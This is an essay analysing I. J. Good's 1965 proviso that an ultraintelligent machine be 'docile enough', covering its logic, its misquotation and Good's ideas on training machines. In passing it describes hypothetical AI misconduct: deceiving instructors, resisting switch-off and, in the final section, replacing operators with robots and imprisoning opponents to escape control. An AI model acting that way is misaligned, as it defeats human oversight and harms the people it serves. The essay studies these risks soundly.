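# I. J. Good's 1965 proviso that an ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough"

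## Good's 1965 paper and its sentence about control

In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good argued that the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far outdoes people at every kind of thinking, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers mostly call such a machine "superintelligent". Good's proviso is an early statement in a technical publication of the worry that people may be unable to direct or stop a machine much cleverer than they are, which now has a large literature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell each quoted Good's sentence decades later, and each replaced docility with something else.

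### Good and the paper

Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and in May 1941 joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was the main statistician there under Alan Turing, then the chess champion Hugh Alexander, then the mathematician Max Newman. He also worked out more than half of the theory for using Colossus, the electronic computer that Newman's group used against German teleprinter ciphers. Turing taught him the board game Go, and they talked about machine intelligence and automatic chess, as Good recalled in an interview with the statistician David Banks, *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996).

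After the war Good lectured at Manchester, where he had a small part in the university's computer project, and then spent eleven years at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Around 1959 he also consulted for IBM for a few weeks, and the company asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. It learned by changing the strengths of the connections between simple units. Good told Banks that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb had provoked him to write about ultraintelligent machines. He had already made part of the argument in a 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, where he used the word "explosion" for what happens once a machine can design a better one.

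Good's proviso appears in his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper began as two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and one at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, in January 1963. Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended" version in May 1964, which was published in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. The volume has a 1965 copyright, though some bibliographies list the paper under 1966. If the amendments were slight, the argument is probably a year or two older than the usual date of 1965.

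Good's paper runs to nearly sixty pages, and the section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four of them. Good does not mention control in the abstract. He thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain a vast artificial neural network, so he wanted to know how a brain stores and recalls information. The longest section, some twenty pages, is on Hebb's theory that the brain holds a memory or a thought as an assembly of nerve cells that excite one another. Good's own variant adds smaller groups, "subassemblies", which several assemblies can share. Other sections deal with communication, information retrieval and the physical basis of meaning.

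The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### The argument

The argument itself takes up one short paragraph. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better still.
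4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make",
6. provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition requires the machine to be far ahead of the best person in every field. A program that beats everyone at chess does not meet it, and neither does one that equals a good engineer at engineering. Since machine design is a field, any machine that meets the definition is far better at it than the best human designers. The definition does not show that anyone will ever build such a machine.

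The intelligence explosion does not follow from the definition alone. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010), where he quotes Good but stops just before the proviso. People design the first machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each one after it.

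Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument has two gaps that he didn't address. First, a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Chalmers gets his sequence of ever more intelligent machines only if each machine does what it is capable of, and he allows for "defeaters" such as a disaster, a lack of inclination, or people who step in to prevent it. Second, the first machine is by definition better than people at designing machines, but the second will be better than the first only if more intelligence keeps bringing more skill at designing intelligence. The improvements might instead shrink or run into physical limits. Neither gap defeats the argument, and a few rounds of improvement might be enough to leave people far behind.

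In August 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because there was an easier and well-known way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. In his concluding section he judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

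Good called the ultraintelligent machine the "last invention" that people "need" make. He meant that once a machine can invent better than any person, people can leave the inventing to it and still get the benefit. He did not predict that they would stop inventing or become unable to.

The proviso is the only condition in the paragraph, and Good did not define "docile" there. In ordinary use, a docile pupil or animal readily accepts teaching and direction. In Good's sentence, the word must also cover giving people a usable explanation of how to control the machine. He probably meant "tell" literally, since he expected the machine to handle ordinary language and in time to teach its own instructor.

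### "This point"

Immediately after the proviso, Good wrote, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction ..."

Good's phrase "this point" could refer to the intelligence explosion, the proviso, or both. The proviso is mentioned nearest to the phrase, so a reader who sees the paragraph on its own will naturally assume he meant that. The paragraphs that follow suggest he meant the explosion, because they discuss whether it would happen rather than how to keep the machine under control. Good turns to a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and he answers that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit with new equipment. He then offers Bowden's remark as evidence that highly intelligent people can overlook the "intelligence explosion".

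The references also fit this reading. For the explosion Good cites three works, all his own: a book review from 1951, the IBM lecture of 1959 and a 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence. He had some reason to call the point seldom made if he could find no one else to cite. Chalmers names an earlier science fiction story, John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), as a forerunner of the idea that machines might go on producing cleverer machines.

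Good was probably thinking mainly of the intelligence explosion, and included the proviso as part of the same thought. How much credit he gets depends on what "this point" refers to. If it refers to the proviso, he was complaining in print in 1965 that scientists neglected the control of very intelligent machines. If it refers to the explosion, his complaint was about neglect of the explosion, and the proviso was a passing qualification.

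Good was not complacent about the outcome, though. A page or so later he tries to estimate the machine's value. He cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggests that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The joke makes a serious point, that the value might be an enormous negative number. On the positive side he put a good chance that the human race would survive indefinitely, and on the negative side the possibility that it would become redundant. He expected the machines to create social problems and perhaps to solve them, and he expected people to fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" love them. He insisted that these remarks seemed to him "very real and urgent", and that they too deserved emphasis "outside of science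 fiction". So Good did want scientists to take the dangers seriously, whatever "this point" refers to. But he said no more about control, and he left out the proviso when he returned to the "last invention" in his conclusions.

Few people took up the invitation at the time. Chalmers writes that the article was "largely unappreciated", and for decades most of the discussion went on outside universities. But the film director Stanley Kubrick did visit Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to the Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*. The film's computer, HAL, is far from docile.

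### Control and alignment

Researchers now divide the worry behind the proviso into two problems, neither of which had its current name when Good wrote. The control problem is how people can keep the power to direct, correct or stop a machine more capable than they are. The alignment problem is how to make a machine's aims match what people want, so that it acts well even when nobody can stop it.

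A driving lesson shows the difference between control and alignment. The instructor has control because a second brake pedal can stop a reckless pupil, whatever the pupil wants. After the test, the pupil drives alone in a car without that pedal, and everybody else on the road depends on alignment, meaning that the pupil wants to drive safely. Either can exist without the other, since an alert instructor can stop a reckless pupil and a careful driver can drive safely alone.

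The driving lesson also shows why an ultraintelligent machine would be hard to control. The instructor's brake pedal is useful because the instructor drives better than the pupil and can see when to brake. An ultraintelligent machine would be like a pupil who drives far better than the instructor, may notice things on the road that the instructor misses, and may know ways of driving that make the pedal useless. Good's proviso is like asking this pupil where to fit the pedal, because it relies on the machine to tell us how to keep it under control.

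Turing had raised the question of control in 1951. In a passage that the computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing imagined that people might keep thinking machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that even then we should, as a species, "feel greatly humbled". Good's method needs the machine's help, whereas a power switch works without it as long as the machine cannot prevent anyone from reaching the switch. Although Good's sentence refers to control, that control depends on the machine's own disposition, and a machine with the wrong disposition could keep quiet or give bad advice.

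This makes the proviso's role in the argument unclear. If the machine is not docile, the explosion might not happen, or it might happen anyway and no longer be good news. It is also unclear what would satisfy the condition. Something would have to make the machine docile, and somebody would have to judge it docile "enough" before relying on what it said about how to control it. A further, historical question is whether Good foresaw the control and alignment problems in these eleven words, which he did not follow up, or only noticed something for other people to worry about.

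## What the proviso adds to the argument, and what is lost without it

Good attached the proviso to his claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but not to his prediction of an intelligence explosion. As he wrote it, a machine that was not docile could still set off the explosion, but people could not count on being able to stop inventing.

Good needed a condition like "docile enough" because up to that point he had described only what the machine could do. A machine that can out-invent everybody is no use to people unless it invents things for them. If it doesn't, they still have to invent things themselves.

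### "Need" and "will"

It is easy to misremember Good's phrase as "the last invention that man *will* ever make". An excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention* appeared on the website io9 under the title *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, with no "need" in it. The two claims come apart once the machine does anything other than obey:

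| What the machine does | Do people still need to invent? | Can people still invent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys people and invents for them | No | Yes, if they enjoy it |
| Takes charge and provides for people well | No | As far as the machine allows |
| Ignores people and leaves them alone | Yes | Yes |
| Takes charge and treats people badly | Yes, starting with a way to regain control | As far as the machine allows |
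| Kills everyone | Nobody remains to need anything | No |

Good was describing a machine that obeys people and invents for them. A machine that killed everyone would also be the last invention, because nobody would remain to invent anything else. So if Good had called the machine the last invention that man "will" ever make, instead of the last that man "need" ever make, the sentence could be true of the best outcome or the worst. Only "need" and the proviso together pick out the outcome he was recommending.

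### Necessary, sufficient or neither

When a parent tells a child that she can go out provided that she has done her homework, the parent usually means that she can go if she has done it and must stay in if she hasn't. Doing the homework is then both a sufficient and a necessary condition for going out.

Even if the machine is docile enough to explain how to control it, people may still have something left that they need to invent. The explanation might be mistaken or too hard to follow, and people would then need to invent something better. Good's claim is therefore too strong if his proviso is read as a sufficient condition.

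The case for docility as a necessary condition is stronger. A method of controlling the machine is itself an invention. If the machine won't supply one, people have to invent it themselves, and the machine was not the last invention they needed. This would explain why Good put the condition in his sentence about the last invention and not in a separate warning about danger.

Even so, the machine doesn't strictly have to be docile to be the last invention people need to make. People might invent a way to control it before they switch it on, as Bostrom later demanded, and so not need the machine to tell them how. Or an uncontrolled machine might look after people so well that they never needed another invention.

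The proviso fits a situation in which people have built an ultraintelligent machine but don't yet know how to control it. Barrat thinks Good did not expect people to know how, so the machine would have to tell them. Good's wording doesn't quite prove this, since he could have expected people to know part of the method already. But it suggests that he pictured people building the machine first and learning to control it afterwards, an order that would be hard to justify for a nuclear reactor.

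### The steps between docility and safety

The word "enough" is also weaker than it looks. Good did not ask for a machine docile enough to be safe. He asked for one docile enough to *tell* us something, and for the telling to make anybody safe, all of the following have to hold:

1. A method of controlling the machine exists.
2. The machine knows the method or can work it out.
3. The machine tells people the method, truthfully and completely.
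4. People understand the method and apply it.
5. The method still works on the machine's successors.

Docility bears directly only on the step in which the machine tells people how to keep it under control. Whether people could trust that advice is a large separate question, and the other steps can fail even if the machine is perfectly honest.

No amount of intelligence will find a method that doesn't exist. Geometers looked for a general way to trisect an angle with ruler and compass for some two thousand years before Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that there isn't one, and a cleverer geometer could only have proved this sooner. Asking a docile machine to stop works only while it stays docile, and people want a method of control mainly for when it no longer is.

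Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. That includes the study of machines, so if anyone can work out how to keep it under control, it can. But being better than people at a problem doesn't guarantee solving it. Good expected the first machine to contain a vast neural network whose behaviour his own theory would only partly explain, so the machine would have to understand itself much better than its makers did to find a method of control.

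Then people have to follow the explanation. Good expected that the machine would in time teach its instructor "rapidly", but he also thought that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which limits what even a very good teacher can get across. People can follow instructions they don't understand, as patients do when they take pills, but they may not notice when the instructions stop working. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, raise a related worry about AI companies, which now hand much of their own research to AI systems. As people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

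Knowing how to control an ultraintelligent machine is no use if nobody applies the method. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, considered building rules of conduct into a superhuman machine. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would therefore favour the more dangerous machines. His argument applies to Good's proviso whenever the method of control reduces the machine's performance. A docile machine could give excellent advice on how to control it, and its owners could ignore that advice because a rival was about to overtake them.

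Good's wording is weakest on the machine's successors. He wanted the first ultraintelligent machine to tell us how to keep it under control, but the intelligence explosion consists of the machines that come after it. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all of these, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" We can't be sure that a control method fitted to the first machine will work on the tenth if we can't guess the principles behind the tenth. Banning new machines wouldn't solve this problem, because Good thought that a machine could improve itself "out of all recognition" just by acquiring new equipment. Even a small failure rate adds up over many redesigns, so a method with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each one has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred.

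Good could have replied that a docile first machine would make its successors docile too. This might well work, since a machine that far surpasses people at design is better able than they are to check a new one. But it relies heavily on the first machine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) warns that a single AI system with the wrong aims might deliberately corrupt every system after it.

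Speed would make all of this harder. Ord's main subject is how fast an explosion could go. In the most extreme mathematical models, capability passes every finite level before some fixed date. He shows that this can't happen unless the time between generations of machines shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he expects that something would stop the real process before then. Suppose the first successor took a year to produce and each later one took half as long as the one before. The tenth would take about seventeen hours, so people who wanted fresh advice for each machine would have less than a day to hear, understand and act on it.

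Suppose each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how people could have little better than an even chance of controlling what follows, even if the machine is very probably docile.

Another difficulty is that Good wrote "us" as though humanity as a whole would instruct the machine, when a docile machine might obey whoever was in a position to instruct it. Chan and colleagues treat the erosion of checks on power as a danger distinct from loss of control. One of their examples is a state that turns a modest military lead into a decisive one, which it could do with perfectly docile machines.

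### How likely docility has to be

Good's estimate of the machine's value can help us ask how confident people should be, before they build it, that they can control it. He suggested that the machine would be worth a megakeynes, or a million times as much as Keynes. If Keynes was worth 10¹¹ pounds, that is about 10¹⁷ pounds.

Good compared the machine's value with the cost of building it. He thought that a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating every neuron of a brain, at ten dollars each, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than about a "millikeynes", or 10⁸ pounds. If people can lose only money, staking 10⁸ pounds to win 10¹⁷ breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so almost any chance justifies the attempt.

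But Good also wrote that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain, and this changes the sum completely. A simple calculation that Good did not make shows how much. Let V be the gain from a machine that people control and L the loss from one that they don't, both compared with what would happen if nobody built it. Let p be the probability of control. Leaving aside the cost of construction, the expected value of building the machine is

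pV − (1 − p)L

which is zero when

p = L / (V + L).

If an uncontrolled machine would cause a loss as large as the gain from a controlled one, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of control is above 50 per cent. With a megakeynes at stake either way, a 60 per cent chance of control makes the machine worth 0.2 megakeynes on average, and a 40 per cent chance makes it worth minus 0.2. If the loss would be nine times the gain, the chance of control must be above 90 per cent, compared with one in a thousand million when the possible loss is ignored.

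The probability in this formula must cover the whole chain of steps, including successors, and not just docility. The 59 per cent chance from the earlier illustration is high enough if the loss equals the gain, but far too low if the loss is nine times as large.

How L compares with V depends on how people would fare without the machine. If Good was right that human survival depends on building one early, and people would otherwise die out soon, then a machine that destroyed them would take from them only the time they had left. L is then very small compared with V, and building the machine is worth the risk even if docility is unlikely. If people would do well without it, L is enormous, because they are risking their whole future to improve it. Good's opening sentence therefore weakens his proviso, because the worse people's prospects are without the machine, the less docility they should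 insist on.

Even in a desperate situation, people might do better to wait. Suppose they would have a 60 per cent chance of controlling a machine if they built it now, and a 90 per cent chance if they first spent twenty years working on control. If they have an 80 per cent chance of surviving those twenty years, waiting gives them a 72 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of ending up with a machine they control, so they should wait. If they have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving, waiting gives them only a 54 per cent chance, and they should build at once. Good's advice to build the machine early depends on such a comparison, which he didn't make.

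The value could also be negative when the machine is docile. Good's example of a bad outcome was that the human race might become redundant, and his proviso does nothing to prevent this. A machine that does all the inventing makes human inventors redundant even if it does exactly what people ask.

### Good's own omission

Good himself drops the proviso in his Conclusions, some 45 pages after the paragraph about control. There he judges it more probable than not that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the century "and that it will be the last invention that man need make", because it will lead to an intelligence explosion. Earlier, he had required docility for the step from the explosion to the last invention. He also leaves the uncertain sign and human redundancy out of the Conclusions.

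Good may have left the proviso out of this sentence for brevity. But if it still applies, he was giving a better than even chance that a *docile* ultraintelligent machine would be built within the century, because "more probable than not" covers both the machine's being built and its being the last invention people need. Someone who put the chance of the machine at 70 per cent would then have to put the chance of its being docile, once built, above 71 per cent.

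So either Good was fairly confident that the machine would be docile, or he wasn't thinking about it when he wrote his Conclusions. The second seems more likely, because in his next sentence he predicts that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". It would be odd to find the result unimaginable and still be confident that the machine would obey people.

### Quotations with and without the proviso

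Good himself left the proviso out of his Conclusions, so a writer who omits it has a precedent. In 1993 Vinge quoted Good's paragraph with the proviso and then, after an ellipsis, the line from the Conclusions without it, but he did not remark on the difference. He complained that Good had understood the runaway growth but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He objected that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

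Vinge's comparison with rabbits is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a very clever machine will naturally serve people, but Good made obedience a condition. The comparison omits that people will design the first ultraintelligent machine and can at least try to make it docile, whereas rabbits did not design people. Good also thought of the machine as more than a tool. He wondered whether it could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it when it became obsolete, though he seems to have assumed that they would still be able to. Vinge was right, however, that Good did not take the argument far enough, since the condition is reassuring only if there is some reason to expect it to hold.

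Other writers who kept the proviso drew more attention to the danger. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, called the passage "oft-quoted" and included the proviso, and Yudkowsky and Russell quoted it too. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) wrote that he had only ever seen the paper cited for this one paragraph. He quoted it with the proviso and commented that making our "last invention" gives up our influence over the future. That doesn't follow on Good's terms, since people who control a docile machine keep their influence and probably gain more. Kaufman's comment makes sense if the machine is the last invention that people *will* make, or if he doubts that the proviso will hold.

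Barrat complains that writers often omit the second half of the sentence and nearly always omit the paper's opening claim about survival, though he gives no count. He also quotes the short version himself before restoring the rest, and the ending changes how he describes Good's view. After the short version, he says Good thought the explosion "inescapable and beneficial". After the full sentence, he says Good was "acutely aware" that such machines could turn out disastrously. A single clause is weak support for "acutely", although Good's remark about the uncertain sign does show that he was aware of the danger.

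Only some writers who end the quotation at "ever make" mark the cut. Carl McBride's *Scientists in silico?* (2017), which argues that AI systems will eventually do most scientific research, ends it with an ellipsis, so a careful reader can tell that something is missing. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* puts a full stop where Good had a comma. The next paragraph on that page is about Kubrick consulting Good for *2001* and its "paranoid" computer HAL, a famous example of a machine that isn't docile, but the quotation above it omits Good's condition that the machine be docile.

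Without the proviso, Good seems to promise unconditionally that once people build one sufficiently intelligent machine, they will never need to invent anything again. The benefits appear to follow from intelligence alone. Someone who reads only this version would naturally consider Good a simple optimist and suppose that the worry about control came from somebody else.

The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, also ends the quotation with a full stop at "ever make", leaving out the part of the sentence in which Good raised a worry about control in 1965. Donoho thinks that talk of an "AI Singularity" misdescribes recent progress, which he attributes to researchers sharing data and code and competing on common problems. In his account, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who acknowledges that Good had the idea first, introduced intellectuals to the idea of the Singularity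 in 2005, and Yudkowsky and others then drew attention to AI alignment. A reader could easily conclude that the idea of an intelligence explosion was around for decades before anyone attached a worry about control to it.

Ending the quotation earlier does less harm. Ord stops at "left far behind", before the claim about the last invention, much as Chalmers did. Good's argument for the explosion doesn't depend on docility, so this cut doesn't make a conditional claim unconditional. Ord then discusses the dangers in his own words. The restrictions he suggests, which people would impose without waiting for a machine to tell them how, include careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how fast capability may rise each month, and enforced pauses.

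Writers can also take up Good's idea without quoting the paragraph that contains the proviso. Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026), a short popular summary of the paper, covers machines that design smarter machines and the ethics of turning one off, but not how people would keep one under control. Chan and colleagues cite Good for the intelligence explosion and discuss control at length as a separate risk. They argue that automating AI research could itself weaken human oversight by taking people out of the work and leaving them less time to respond. The proviso leaves this out, because Good wrote as if docility were a property that the first machine either has or lacks. If Chan and colleagues are right, the explosion that is supposed to make the machine so valuable also makes Good's condition harder to meet.

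## What Good expected to make the machine docile

Good used the word "docile" once in his 1965 paper, without explaining how to make a machine docile. He also wrote about the aims of very intelligent machines in 1959, 1962, 1970 and 1982. Together, these texts suggest that he expected people to bring the machine up rather like a child, with rewards and penalties, and hoped that it would turn out well disposed towards them. Good described the upbringing but never spelled out its link to the good disposition, so that link is mostly inference.

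### A word for pupils

"Docile" comes from the Latin *docilis*, "easily taught". Webster's 1913 dictionary, published three years before Good was born, already marks the bare sense "teachable" as obsolete. It gives the current sense as "disposed to be taught; tractable; easily managed", with a docile child as the example. It also quotes a remark that the elephant is both docile and "docible", an old word meaning able to learn. An ultraintelligent machine is docible by definition, since learning is an intellectual activity, but whether it is docile depends on its disposition, which its intelligence doesn't determine.

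If Good meant "easily managed", his proviso is nearly circular, because people would already have to be able to manage the machine for it to tell them how to manage it. The proviso makes better sense if "docile" keeps some of its older meaning, "teachable". A machine might accept teaching readily while its instructor still knows more than it does, and it might stay teachable long enough to explain how people can control it later, when it knows far more than they do. People would then have to be teachable too, because the machine would be instructing them. This reading suits the 1965 paper, which keeps returning to the machine's instructor and its education.

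### "The aim of serving human beings"

In his 1959 IBM lecture, Good supposed that a capable enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, would design a better one. People would then hand all problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

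This is blunter than anything in the 1965 paper, and the requirement is different. A nurse who hides a patient's cigarettes may be serving the patient, but she isn't being docile. A machine with the aim Good wanted in 1959 might likewise refuse an order it judged bad for people, whereas the 1965 proviso requires a machine that takes direction. Good may not have noticed that he had changed the requirement, or he may have assumed that a machine with the right aim would also obey.

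Good did not say how to give a machine an aim, and his definition of learning in the same lecture makes it hard to see how teaching could do it. On that definition, an organisation that already has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it changes the procedure in the light of experience in ways that tend to improve the procedure. It can also learn at a higher level, by improving the way it improves its procedures, and so on upwards. Learning does not change the aim at any level. A chess program that learns in this sense gets better at winning but never comes to prefer a draw. So a machine can learn to serve people better only if somebody has already given it the aim of serving them.

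Good's account of the Perceptron, an early neural network that IBM had asked him to evaluate, shows how a machine can be trained without having an aim of its own. In the simplest version, each unit in the middle of the network feeds one of two outputs. The experimenter chooses which output sends back "reinforcement", a signal that strengthens the units feeding it. If she wants one output for squares and the other for circles, she keeps reinforcing the correct output for each shape until she regards the machine's response as satisfactory. The training leaves some units stronger than others, but the aim of telling squares from circles is the experimenter's.

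Good also imagined an automaton that could "reward" itself. If it could detect that it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could reinforce the procedure that had worked, without making any outward response. He compared this to a child's pleasure in understanding things, which he remembered feeling at three. Such a machine would probably learn faster, but its instructor would no longer control all of its rewards. In 1959 Good was interested in how a machine could detect that it had classified things well, and he didn't discuss how self-reward would affect the instructor's authority.

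Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the size at which the explosion begins, so people would go almost straight from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. The lecture's one practical precaution was to favour work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. The extra time would help whether or not the machines turned out to be docile.

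### Raising a baby Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how people might train a machine with a structure partly like a brain's. They would begin as with a baby, using demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement (rewards and penalties). Later they would also talk to it, while continuing the reinforcement. Good thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Much more money would probably raise it to the level of a baby, and a little more would raise it to that of a baby Newton. People could then educate it, teach it its own construction and "ask it to design" a larger and far more economical machine.

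Good seems to have taken for granted that the machine would usually agree. The exception was a selfish machine that wouldn't design its own replacement. Here, as later in 1965, he would let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This removes an obstacle to progress but does nothing about the selfishness. If anything, it rewards the selfishness by letting the machine grow. Parents who gave way whenever a child was selfish would expect more selfishness.

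Elsewhere in the essay, Good did make the machine's motives a condition. He wrote that machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if they were "properly 'motivated'", and that they would need to, because their own success would bring overpopulation and unemployment. He anticipated the objection that a machine can't be properly motivated if it feels no pleasure or pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain.

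The missile example shows that a machine without feelings can pursue a goal, but it doesn't show how to motivate one *properly*, since a missile that locks on to the wrong aircraft pursues it just as hard. Real pleasure and pain would let an instructor reward and punish the machine, as a parent does a child. They would also give the machine its own reason to avoid punishment, which it could do by behaving well, by hiding what it had done or by removing the instructor's power to punish.

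Good's arrangements for authority are just as incomplete. People would give orders to low-grade robots, but Good thought the robots' "brains" would probably be inside the main machines. If a person's orders to a robot conflicted with a main machine's goals, the machine would have the advantage because it would be doing the robot's thinking.

Good wanted there to be only one main machine in the end, an "oracle" controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he suggested, the two could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide" to join into a single machine. Good was probably half joking, since he followed this with "Oracles of the world unite!" But neither government would have built its machine in order to merge it with the enemy's. Machines that merged on their own initiative would have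 stopped obeying their owners, and it is hard to see why they would then obey the United Nations.

### A rule for learning

By 1965 Good had a more detailed picture of the training. He recommended giving the machine something like sight and touch, and perhaps artificial limbs, because humans would do much of the teaching and would find it easier if the machine could act in the physical world. He expected it to learn from reward and penalty as long as its designers chose the right settings for the network and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. He thought that a well-designed machine of a billion components might be "educable to ultra-intelligence", and that a much more carelessly designed one might do equally well with ten trillion. More components might therefore make up for careless design where intelligence was concerned, but he did not say whether they could do the same for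 docility.

The network would store what it learned in the strengths of its artificial synapses, the connections between its units. Good's rule for changing them has four parts:

1. Each connection has one of a fixed set of strengths.
2. When a connection helps to activate or inhibit a unit, it has a small chance of moving up one step.
3. When it goes unused for a certain time, it has a small chance of moving down one step.
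4. The stronger it already is, the smaller its chance of moving up with use and the greater its chance of moving down with disuse.

Good made the changes random because the strengths would otherwise vary too quickly for the machine to be useful. The downward steps keep every connection from reaching full strength, which he said would be disastrous.

A small invented example shows where this leads. Let the strengths run from 0 to 9. Suppose that a connection of strength s has a chance of (9 − s)/1000 of moving up each time the network uses it, and a chance of s/1000 of moving down each time the network doesn't. If the network uses it on a fraction f of occasions, its average change per occasion is

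[f(9 − s) − (1 − f)s] / 1000 = (9f − s) / 1000,

so its strength drifts towards 9f. A connection that the network uses two thirds of the time settles at around 6, and one that it uses a third of the time settles at around 3. The strengths become a rough record of how often the network has used each connection.

Good's rule for strengthening connections could explain how a machine learns, but not why it would obey. He wrote that a connection grows stronger when it is "successfully used", and by success he meant only that it had helped activate or inhibit a unit, whether or not the instructor approved. A connection that helps the machine deceive its instructor grows stronger by the same rule as one that helps it answer honestly.

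The instructor's influence has to come from somewhere else. In his account of how a baby learns to speak, Good assumed that the brain has "pleasure centers" that provide reinforcement, and that they usually respond when the baby makes a sound matching one it has recently heard. The parents add their own reward by paying attention when the baby pronounces something new. A theory of docility would need to explain what a machine's pleasure centers should respond to and how an instructor's reward would reach the right connections, but Good did not explain either.

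The rule also implies that unused lessons fade. Suppose deferring to the instructor is a habit stored in connections like those in the example, and the machine, as it comes to know more, defers on a third of occasions instead of two thirds. The strength of the habit would fall from about 6 towards 3, and it would be halfway there after about 700 occasions. People could slow this by giving the machine regular practice at taking orders, but they would have to know that the habit was fading.

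Even a machine that had learned to behave well might be unable to tell us how to control it. Good expected reinforcement to produce what he called judgements, decisions whose logic the machine's designers don't fully understand. In the 1959 lecture he distinguished understanding from behaving correctly, and he thought understanding was mainly a matter of being able to put something into words. His example was one of the best breaststroke swimmers at his old school, who was exceptionally intelligent but quite incapable of describing how he swam. The proviso requires the machine to *tell* us how to keep it under control, so a machine that had learned to obey but couldn't explain how to control it would not satisfy the proviso.

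The long middle sections of the 1965 paper add little about motive or control. "Control" there usually refers to a central region of the brain that, on the theory Good adopted, steadies the activity of the cortex. The more active the cortex is, the more this region inhibits the parts that are still quiet, so no group of cells can set off the whole cortex. Good likened this to controlling an atomic reactor. In a machine, this kind of control would prevent something like a seizure, whatever the machine's aims. The nearest thing to a motive is what psychologists call "set", a frame of mind that affects which thought comes next, and Good took it as given in his formulas.

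Good's theory of meaning unintentionally shows how a machine could understand people and still not obey them. In his theory, the meaning of a statement to a particular listener is how it changes the probability of each possible next thought. His measure for each thought is the logarithm of its probability ratio, which is the probability if the listener has been told the statement divided by the probability if the listener has been told that the statement is false. A machine told that its operator was about to switch it off might become much more likely to think about saving its work and about stopping the operator. Both changes would be part of what the statement means to the machine.

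### The operators and the switch

Good was more worried in 1970, when he repeated in *Some future social repercussions of computers* that people might build an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He stressed both its promise and its dangers, and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers (Good, 1970). The blogger lukeprog (2012) quotes the main passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk. Good hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards". In the 1965 proviso, the machine tells people how to control it, but in 1970 he wanted people to work on the safeguards themselves before the machine existed.

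He also explained why people could not rely on switching off the power, which Turing had suggested in 1951. The machine could first recommend that its operators be well-paid older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots, so that nobody was left to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later imprison or execute them.

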